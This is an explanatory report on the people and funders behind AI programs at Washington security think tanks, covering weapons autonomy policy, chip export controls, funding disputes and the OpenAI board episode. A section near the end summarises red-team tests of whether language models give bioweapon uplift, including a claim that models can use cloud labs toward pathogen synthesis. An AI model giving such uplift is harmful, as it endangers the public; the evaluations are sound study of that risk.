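# Who leads AI work at Washington's national-security think tanks

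## The first AI programs and the people who founded them, to 2021

A think tank is an organization outside government that researches policy and tries to inform the people who make it. Washington has many, and a handful specialize in national security or have large programs on it, including the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Atlantic Council and the Hudson Institute. Their staff write reports, brief officials, testify to Congress and often take jobs in the administrations they advised. Artificial intelligence has been one of their main subjects since about 2017, and a fairly small group of people has led that work.

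Most of these institutions depend on donations from foundations, wealthy individuals and companies, including defense contractors and technology firms. Some also take money from US agencies or foreign governments. RAND, by contrast, grew out of an Army Air Forces project in the 1940s and still does much of its defense research in federally funded research centers, which nonprofits run under long-term contracts for government agencies. The Air Force, the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense each sponsor one at RAND. The sponsor pays for the research and has a large say in what gets studied, and RAND's researchers get access to data that outsiders rarely see. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service (CSET, 2025), and a single philanthropic funder has paid for most of its work.

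Experts in this field often discuss export controls and catastrophic risk. Export controls require a government license to sell certain goods or technology abroad, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident, war or loss of human control. Much of the debate among these experts is about how much catastrophic risk to accept to stay ahead of China.

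### Paul Scharre and the rules for autonomous weapons

The AI work at CNAS grew out of an older debate about weapons. Paul Scharre, who ran it, was an Army Ranger in Iraq in 2007 when his unit came across a roadside bomb. He told TIME that he expected a technician in a bomb suit but instead saw a small robot roll up to defuse it. After several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, he went to work in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, according to his CNAS biography, *Paul Scharre*.

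That directive, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed on November 21, 2012, sets Pentagon policy for weapons that can pick their own targets. Its central distinction is between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definitions from a later version. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further input, even if an operator is watching and could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already chosen. A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has picked out is semi-autonomous, even though the pilot cannot call the missile back.

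The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is best known for requiring that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Its other requirements are more concrete. Testing must establish that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement in the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for new instructions. After a software change, testers must check that existing safety features still work.

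Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapons need only follow ordinary procurement rules. The same is true of autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle under human supervision against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, as long as the weapons do not select people as targets. Ordinary rules also cover non-lethal systems aimed at equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve any other autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive these conditions, except for the legal review.

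The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, and it never defines "appropriate." Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed its chance to clarify this when it reissued the directive in January 2023. Scharre, by then long out of government, annotated the new text and pointed out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the central phrase had not changed. He added that changing it would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it.

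The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also loosened some rules from the 2012 version and tightened others. Testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave, rather than "ensure" it, and Scharre called the new wording softer. Supervised autonomous weapons can now defend uncrewed ships and vehicles without senior review. But a weapon now needs limits on the area in which it operates as well as on time, and a substantially modified weapon must be reviewed again.

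In mid-2026 the phrase about human judgment still had no clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the Senate Armed Services Committee had by then approved a draft defense bill that would write the Pentagon's internal review process into law. The draft would also require that operators have some way to intervene or shut a weapon down, and would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

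Scharre left the Pentagon for CNAS in 2013. CNAS started an Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative in about 2017 and added a task force in March 2018, with Scharre as executive director. Its co-chairs were Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University. In the launch transcript (CNAS, 2018), Scharre listed keeping the United States a global leader in AI as the first goal and mentioned safe and responsible use later. Work compared AI to the Space Race and said the country should have a national AI agency. The third speaker, Amir Husain, ran SparkCognition, an AI company that was working for the Air Force.

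Scharre's book of the same year, *Army of None*, expresses more worry than the task force's agenda did. In a New York talk about the book, Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Scharre compared two weapons that hunt enemy radars. A pilot who fires an American anti-radiation missile knows the radar is there, while the operator of an Israeli Harpy drone needs only a hunch that radars may be in the area. The Harpy can search over hundreds of kilometers and loiter for up to two and a half hours, and it attacks what it finds, so the person who launches it no longer knows exactly what will happen.

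That loss of knowledge makes accidents dangerous. When a semi-autonomous weapon malfunctions, it tends to make one mistake, because a person has to choose the next target and may notice the problem. An autonomous weapon that misreads its surroundings can repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition or someone stops it. The harm depends on how fast the weapon acts and how long people take to step in. If an army fields a thousand copies, all of them share the flaw. Scharre cites the Patriot air-defense system as a warning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British and an American jet and killed three airmen while trained crews were at the controls.

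The other half of Scharre's argument concerns escalation. In May 2010, American share prices fell by almost a tenth and mostly recovered within minutes, as trading algorithms reacted to one another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre asked whether militaries could stumble into a "flash war" the same way, with machines reacting too quickly for people to control. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices plunge, but hostile armies have no outside authority to halt them in the same way.

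The flash war is an analogy, and no war has yet started that way. At least 30 countries operate defenses with automatic modes, such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, and have done so for decades. Scharre says as much in the New York talk, and explains that these modes exist because a big enough salvo of missiles would overwhelm any human crew. Speed is therefore the best argument both for and against autonomy. Scharre also describes a US anti-ship missile of the 1980s that could search for Soviet ships by itself. The Navy retired it in the 1990s, and one problem people there described was that nobody wanted to fire an expensive missile without knowing where the ships were. Drones weaken that restraint, because a drone that finds nothing can fly home. The argument depends on whether armed forces will keep tight limits on autonomous weapons when letting them search freely no longer risks wasting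 an expensive missile.

Scharre told TIME that this concern with accidents is a minority view among national-security people, who tend to put staying ahead of competitors first. Jason Matheny shared the concern and soon had a great deal of funding to act on it.

### Jason Matheny and the founding of CSET

Matheny started in public health. While helping to run a project against HIV in India, he learned that scientists had built the polio virus from scratch, and he began reading about biotechnology and risk. He kept coming across the name of Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), Matheny emailed Marshall without knowing whether the address was right, and Marshall wrote back. A few years later Matheny joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence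 agencies. He oversaw an experiment there that pooled the forecasts of tens of thousands of ordinary people to predict world events, and in 2015 he became director. Asked what he would like future historians to remember him for, Matheny joked, "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater."

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $55 million over five years for Matheny to launch CSET. Critics later emphasized this funding. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued that security officials are often too focused on technological superiority, and that a country can be ahead and still suffer accidents, enter an arms race or face pressure to strike first. It took the point from *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by Richard Danzig,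 a former secretary of the Navy. The funder thought that well-informed officials who took accidents seriously might lower those risks, and that Matheny had the standing to advise them.

Open Philanthropy, the funder, also had doubts. It worried that it might be too early to give useful advice, and that CSET might bring on premature and potentially harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. It said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, because so much depended on him.

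The founding team included intelligence veterans and people from the funder's circle. William Hannas had been the CIA's lead open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, worked on cybersecurity and statecraft. More funding followed, including a $2 million Hewlett Foundation grant to Georgetown University in November 2019 for a program on AI and cybersecurity.

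CSET described its method as data-driven. It hired data scientists and translators and built large collections of scientific papers, patents, investment records, job postings and Chinese government documents. Analysts then counted things that others had been estimating from anecdotes. For *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET report on the Chinese military's use of AI, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy went through tens of thousands of the military's published purchasing records from 2020, picked out 343 contracts related to AI, and sorted them by purpose. This method misses the most secret purchases, which an army does not publish, but it gave officials evidence they could check.

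CSET reported that by August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Murdick credited the form of its funding, which let researchers choose important topics without committing to short-term deliverables. Contract researchers at RAND rarely had that freedom. But the funding also made CSET dependent on one donor with strong views about which topics were important.

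### Brookings and the talks with Tsinghua

Brookings is older than CNAS or CSET and covers more subjects, and its AI work has been similarly broad. Its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative draws on research centers across the institution, from education and market regulation to China and security, according to Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology*. Chris Meserole, a fellow who studied how authoritarian governments use digital technology, was its deputy director and later its director. The initiative took shape while John Allen, a retired four-star Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, was president of Brookings. Allen resigned in June 2022 during a federal inquiry into whether he had lobbied for Qatar without registering. The Justice Department closed the inquiry in early 2023 without bringing charges.

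Allen's most distinctive AI project was a Track II dialogue with Chinese experts on military uses of AI. Track II talks are unofficial, held among people who know the officials but do not speak for them. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

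The two teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in October 2020, and kept the talks confidential until their leaders published a pair of essays. Fu and Allen (2020) write in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that the teams discussed whether some targets or places should be off limits to AI weapons, how human oversight should work, and what part the two governments should play in writing international rules. They also discussed whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, so that a weapon does not mistake civilians for soldiers. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on a five-step scale, from semi-automated to fully automated.

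Both teams agreed that AI weapons should follow the laws of war and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control," and that the talks should continue. The Pentagon's directive also used the word "appropriate," and Human Rights Watch had disliked its vagueness. In a negotiation that vagueness was useful, because each side could agree to the word without settling what it meant. Allen added that these were the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

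In later rounds, the teams tried to reduce this vagueness by discussing invented scenarios, because real cases of military AI were scarce, and by setting up a working group on vocabulary. The group agreed on 25 terms, although Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, report that the two sides still could not agree on where autonomy ends and intelligence begins. A shared glossary came out in August 2024, according to China Daily. This was a modest result for five years of meetings, but Xiao and Zhu say the teams kept up two dialogues a year even when relations between the governments were at their worst, invited official observers and sent summaries to both capitals.

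Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. In May 2026 the two countries' leaders agreed again to launch a government dialogue, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). It would be hard to show that the Brookings channel caused either decision, since both governments had their own reasons. But because of the channel, each country had a group of people who had already spent years discussing AI with their counterparts.

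### The national commission and the moves into government

While the Brookings team talked with Beijing, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, worked on how to compete with China. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Ylli Bajraktari, a former Pentagon and White House official, was its executive director. The 15 commissioners included Matheny and both co-chairs of the CNAS task force, Moore and Work, who was the commission's vice chair. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also had seats, and their companies stood to sell the government much of what the commission would urge it to buy.

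The commission's final report, published in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages. Its main message was that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. The commission recommended that the Pentagon be ready to use AI throughout its work by 2025 and that annual federal spending on non-defense AI research rise to $32 billion by 2026. It also recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, partly by aligning its export controls on chipmaking machines with those of the Netherlands and Japan, home to the other leading makers of those machines. Its position on weapons was close to Directive 3000.09. It opposed a global treaty banning autonomous weapons, but called on the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

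The commission closed in October 2021. Such commissions usually leave their recommendations for others to take up, but that same month Schmidt and Bajraktari opened a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Schmidt as chair and principal funder and Bajraktari as chief executive. They modeled it on the Special Studies Project, which the Rockefeller family funded in the 1950s and Henry Kissinger directed. Several of the commission's staff joined them, and the new think tank did much the same work without the commission's mandate from Congress.

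By then some people in the field had gone into government. Matheny left CSET in 2021 for the Biden White House. He held three posts there at once, according to ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory. He advised the president on technology and security as a deputy assistant, coordinated the National Security Council's work on the same subjects, and ran the security side of the Office of Science and Technology Policy as one of its deputy directors. Tarun Chhabra, a CSET senior fellow who had also worked at Brookings, became the council's senior director for technology and national security. Buchanan also joined the White House and later became its special adviser on AI. Preparing people for government posts had been one of CSET's stated goals from the beginning, and in its August 2021 announcement it counted among its achievements the former staff who had gone to the National Security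 Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress.

Open Philanthropy had said that Matheny's departure would make it reconsider its support. Murdick took over as director, and in August 2021 the funder recommended another $38.9 million over three years. This brought its total commitment to about $102 million, including the original $55 million and an $8 million grant from that January. Matheny did not return to CSET, and in July 2022 he became president and chief executive of RAND, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* on file with Congress. Open Philanthropy later funded RAND too, which started a dispute.

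## Chip controls, catastrophic risk and the dispute over funding, 2022 to 2024

### Gregory Allen and the chip rules

Gregory Allen joined CSIS in April 2022 from the Pentagon, where he had been director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office then responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. Before that he had worked on competitive strategy at the rocket company Blue Origin, according to CSIS (2022). After he joined CSIS, the Commerce Department issued the chip controls that made him well known in Washington. A year after his move, Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, committed $5 million to set up the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, and CSIS (2023) announced Allen as its first director.

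Those rules came out on October 7, 2022. Sellers now needed a license to ship the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, and officials told them to expect a refusal, so in practice this was a ban. It covered only chips that met two conditions. First, the number of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, had to reach 4,800 trillion. For 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training, that means 300 trillion operations per second. Second, the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips working together, so a fast link distinguishes a data-center chip from one in a games console, which the government was willing to let China buy.

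Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia needed a license to sell it to Chinese customers. In November 2022 the company began offering them the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, which did arithmetic just as fast and needed no license. Nvidia later made the H800 by slowing the links of its newer H100 in the same way, and in December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

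On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed condition. The A800 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is above the 4,800 limit, so it now needed a license too. To stop companies from selling the same silicon in smaller pieces, the department also added a limit on density, the speed score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. An A100 covers about 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design into thirds, each piece would score only 1,664 for speed but still have a density of about 6.0. The new rules covered any data-center chip with a speed score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

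Nvidia responded with the H20. Its speed score was 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lighter licensing requirement could begin. The H20 is slow at training models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them once they are trained.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second | Link speed | License needed under the 2022 rules | License needed under the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
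| A100 | 312 trillion | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 900 GB/s | No | No |

### "Choking off" China

Within days of the October 2022 rules, Allen explained them in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, paid for the paper. The Commerce Department had already restricted Nvidia's and AMD's sales of their best AI chips to China, and when this became public in early September, critics pointed out that it would give Chinese chip designers the customers they had always lacked. Allen agreed with their reasoning but argued that the October rules addressed the problem by blocking what Chinese firms would do next.

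Chinese designers could no longer have advanced AI chips made abroad, because the rules applied to any factory in the world that used American design software or machines. Chinese factories could not buy the American machines they needed to make such chips, and Chinese firms could not buy American parts to build the machines themselves. Allen described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill," and he approved of it.

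Allen also explained why the ban covered all of China. In 2015 the Obama administration had barred Intel from selling its Xeon chips to Chinese military supercomputer centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building leading supercomputers with banned Xeons it got through shell companies. Allen concluded that if China deliberately mixes its military and civilian technology, the only workable way to keep chips from its military is to stop selling them to anyone in China.

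Governments later acted on several gaps that Allen identified in the rules. He warned that nothing stopped Chinese companies from buying chips for data centers in countries such as India and smuggling some home, and the 2023 rules extended the license requirement to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. He was surprised that the chip designer Cambricon was missing from the government's blacklist, and the Commerce Department added it in December 2022. He said the controls would need allies' support, and Japan and the Netherlands announced export limits on their own chipmaking machines in 2023.

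His forecast for Chinese factories was less accurate. Allen wrote that the U.S. government was trying to shut down the 14-nanometer production line at SMIC, China's leading maker of processors. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced, 7-nanometer chip made by SMIC. Allen wrote a report on the phone and discussed the shortcomings of the 2022 rules with The Wire China. He had noticed in 2022 that Chinese firms were stockpiling foreign machines, but said the consequences were not yet clear.

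Allen was interpreting a policy that others had made. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which cites reporting by WIRED, credits the CSET alumni Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan with the key work on the controls. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET.

### Do the controls speed up China's self-reliance?

Critics continued to argue that the controls could backfire. The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023) warned that they might push Chinese chipmakers to innovate and reach the top tier. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argued that Washington had "turbocharged" China's effort to do without American chipmaking machines. CSIS experts are free to contradict one another because the institution takes no positions of its own, as Allen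 (2023) told a congressional commission in *China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies*.

Allen replied at length in late 2024 in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which RAND funded. He argued that China wanted to replace foreign chipmaking machines long before the controls. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap had already set targets, such as making half of the country's equipment for older chips at home by 2020. The United States began the current series of chip controls only in April 2018, when it cut off the telecoms company ZTE. Allen also pointed to solar cells and electric cars, where Chinese companies came to lead even though the United States imposed no controls. In electric cars, Tesla's purchases from local suppliers helped them.

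In the market data Allen examined next, Chinese firms supplied only 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 9.6 percent of what factories in China bought, although one research firm put the second figure at 15 percent. Research spending at eight Chinese equipment makers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold more in China than before, probably because Chinese customers were stocking up. Allen did find one clear drawback, which was that American toolmakers were increasingly supplying Chinese customers from factories in places like Singapore and Malaysia, partly to avoid rules that applied only to goods leaving American soil. In 2021 the three largest American toolmakers sold 1.6 times as much equipment to China as the United States exported there, and by 2024 they sold 3.1 times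 as much.

Allen conceded part of the objection, that fear of controls had clearly made Chinese firms want independence more. After the ZTE case, the memory-chip maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including some from its suppliers, working to remove American technology from its production, though no major controls then applied to it. But Allen argued that the later rules made independence harder to achieve by cutting off American parts and engineers. If the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, he said, China would buy and copy them while still funding its own shipyards, and nobody would call the sales a way of staying ahead.

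The distinction is good, but the data can't settle the matter, as Allen partly admits. Nobody can observe how China would have developed without controls. The slower growth after 2021 might mean that the controls worked, or only that factories were full of stockpiled foreign machines. The figures also leave out Huawei, which publishes no such numbers for its equipment business and has perhaps the strongest reasons of any Chinese company to replace American tools. Allen's firmest conclusion is that China will pursue independence whatever Washington does, so weak controls have most of the drawbacks of strict ones and few of the benefits.

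### Matheny's proposals and RAND's test of bioweapon risk

At RAND, Matheny supported the chip controls and also wanted rules for American AI companies. In April 2023 he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the government should use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president power over industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, large training runs and the resulting models. He proposed that cloud providers with Pentagon contracts verify customers' identities before letting them train large models, and that AI developers with such contracts protect their models against theft. He also suggested research on controls built into chips. Under questioning, he went further and called for a licensing regime for the most capable models.

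One of Matheny's main worries was that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and RAND ran an experiment to test this. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two language models. Every team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. RAND added three more teams, with less relevant expertise, to test how much prior knowledge mattered.

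Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9 on whether the science would work and whether the operation would work. Because an attack fails if either part fails, Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 for science and a 1 for operations gets a 3, where an ordinary average would give it a 5. They found no statistically significant difference between the plans that teams wrote with a model and those written without one.

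That is weaker than a finding that the models gave no help, because with so few teams only a large effect would have shown up. Mouton and colleagues say that differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to a model. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that serious limitations made the study a guide for future research rather than a definitive answer.

The RAND study also tested models from the summer of 2023, and models have improved a great deal since, so its result is best read as a record of what they could do then. In April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology questions on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to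 someone with basic scientific training. Models have been less helpful with laboratory work. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks. Those with language models were no more likely to complete the whole set, though they did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

### How strong was China?

Paul Scharre's second book, *Four Battlegrounds*, came out in February 2023 and sorts national power in AI into data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. Scharre doubts the common belief that China's huge population gives it an edge in data, since American platforms have users worldwide and data collected for one purpose often helps little with another. The United States and its allies have the most leverage in hardware, because a few companies in a few countries make the best chips and the machines that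 produce them. China trains many excellent researchers, but a large share of them go to the United States for graduate school and stay. Scharre uses "institutions" to mean the ability to put the technology to use, which the Pentagon's slow purchasing system and uneasy relations with Silicon Valley make harder. He also returns to his concern about accidents and warns that fear of losing could lead both countries to field systems they have not tested properly.

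Dewey Murdick continued and extended CSET's data-driven work. The center opened the Emerging Technology Observatory, which offers free tools for tracking research and supply chains, and published a framework for classifying the harms that AI causes. In June 2023 Helen Toner, who was still at CSET, argued in *Foreign Affairs* with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding that American fears of Chinese AI were exaggerated. They judged China's language models to be at least two or three years behind, heavily dependent on research published abroad, and held back by censorship and the chip controls. China was also regulating its own companies quite strictly. They concluded that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead.

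The estimate was soon out of date. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to one OpenAI had released months before. This weakens the argument for regulation but does not defeat it, because the harm a rule does depends on both how much it slows American companies and how close their competitors are.

### Toner and the OpenAI board

Toner had also been a director of OpenAI since 2021. On November 17, 2023, she and three other directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

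Part of the quarrel was over a CSET paper that Toner and two co-authors had published in October, on how companies and governments signal their intentions. It compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic, which had held back a chatbot while the release of ChatGPT seemed to set off "frantic corner-cutting" elsewhere. Altman complained to Toner that the paper was harmful at a time when federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. According to Toner, he then told other directors untrue things to get her off the board.

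Toner gave her full account on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever later testified in a lawsuit that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

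Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection, but acknowledged that he should have shown more grace in his dispute with a former director he believed was harming the company. OpenAI's new board relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that a breakdown of trust had led to Altman's removal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The review also found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI released only a summary of the review.

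Both sides describe the episode as a dispute over trust, though they disagree completely about who broke that trust. News coverage often presented it as a fight between safety and profit. The board's job was to supervise a risky technology, so being unable to believe the chief executive's reports about safety would have been a safety problem too.

### The fellows and the funder

A month before Altman's removal, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a young nonprofit that recruits people with technical backgrounds and helps them find posts in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) noted that the three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each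 had one of these fellows, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the pay of people on loan to the government. But Open Philanthropy's main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Critics told Politico that the fellows would turn Congress's attention toward distant catastrophes and away from rules that would constrain AI companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for an industry to place staff where they might write its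 regulations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Horizon had received $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and, in 2023, another $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves the fellows' work to their host offices. Nine of its congressional fellows had gone to Republican offices and six to Democratic ones, and some had published essays against heavy regulation. Open Philanthropy told Politico that Horizon was a separate organization and that the funder took no active part in choosing or placing fellows.

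A second Politico report, in December 2023, concerned RAND. Open Philanthropy had given it $5.5 million that April for a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists another $10.5 million in October, partly for a new center on China. Later gifts included $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and $14 million from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity. The funder let Matheny decide how to spend each one, explaining that his earlier work had impressed it. This kept Open Philanthropy from dictating individual projects, but it also meant relying heavily on one person's judgment, as the funder had at CSET.

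In October, the month of the gift, Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. President Biden signed his order on AI on October 30. Its fourth section used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and share safety test results, much as Matheny had suggested in April. Politico reported that RAND employees had supplied substantial drafts. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz told Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to the Senate in September 2023.

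Cruz accused RAND of helping large AI companies shape rules that would protect them, and of taking part in government censorship. His letter wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, when its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. It also wrongly lists Matheny as a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he had left in December 2023. RAND told Politico that it had given initial recommendations for some provisions, and a spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order.

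There is strong evidence that RAND influenced the order, since Matheny himself told staff about it, but much weaker evidence that the money changed what RAND recommended. Matheny had worried about catastrophic risk for years before these gifts, and a few months after them RAND published the red-team study, whose result was unwelcome to people trying to show that AI was already dangerous. But a donor can also gain influence by funding people who already agree with it. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes a similar point about Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought into the White House on loan from Georgetown. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. Trump revoked Biden's order on January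 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

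## Who leads the programs in 2026, and their ties to government and AI companies

Several AI programs at Washington's security think tanks changed leaders between September 2025 and fall 2026. The following people led the programs at five institutions in December 2026. "By" before a date means the person already held the post on that date.

| Institution and program | Leader | In post since | Earlier government or company posts |
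|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, Technology and National Security Program | Vivek Chilukuri | By December 2025 | Staff of Senator Michael Bennet |
| CSET | Helen Toner | September 2025 (interim), June 2026 (permanent) | OpenAI board |
| CSIS, Wadhwani AI Center | Aalok Mehta | November 2025 | White House, OpenAI, Google |
| RAND, Global and Emerging Risks | Matan Chorev | March 2026 | State Department |
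| RAND, Center on AI, Security, and Technology | Sella Nevo | By July 2026 | Google |
| Carnegie, Technology and International Affairs | Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson | By 2026 | Defense Department (Bateman) |

### What the programs do

Jason Matheny is still president of RAND, but some of the senior managers under him are new. Jim Mitre became chief research officer on January 12, 2026, responsible for setting research priorities and upholding RAND's standards for quality and independence (RAND 2026). He had been executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy and had advised the deputy secretary of defense on AI. Between government jobs, he was chief strategy officer at Govini, a data analytics firm that advises national-security officials.

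Chorev took over Mitre's old division, Global and Emerging Risks. He had been principal deputy director of the State Department's policy planning staff and had earlier worked at Carnegie. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) lists the division's parts, which include a China center, a forecasting project and a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

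The division also houses Nevo's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which continues the work of two older RAND centers, one on technology policy and one on biological threats. Nevo led a team at Google that used machine learning to forecast floods. At RAND he is best known for work on protecting model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. His center has advised the US government and AI companies on data centers that could withstand attack by the most capable states.

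The center also tests models, partly with the nonprofit evaluator METR. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo said models could now use cloud laboratories, which run experiments on remote instructions, to design and make some potentially dangerous products without human involvement. He said they were getting closer to synthesizing pathogens on their own. This differs greatly from the result of RAND's experiment with 2023 models.

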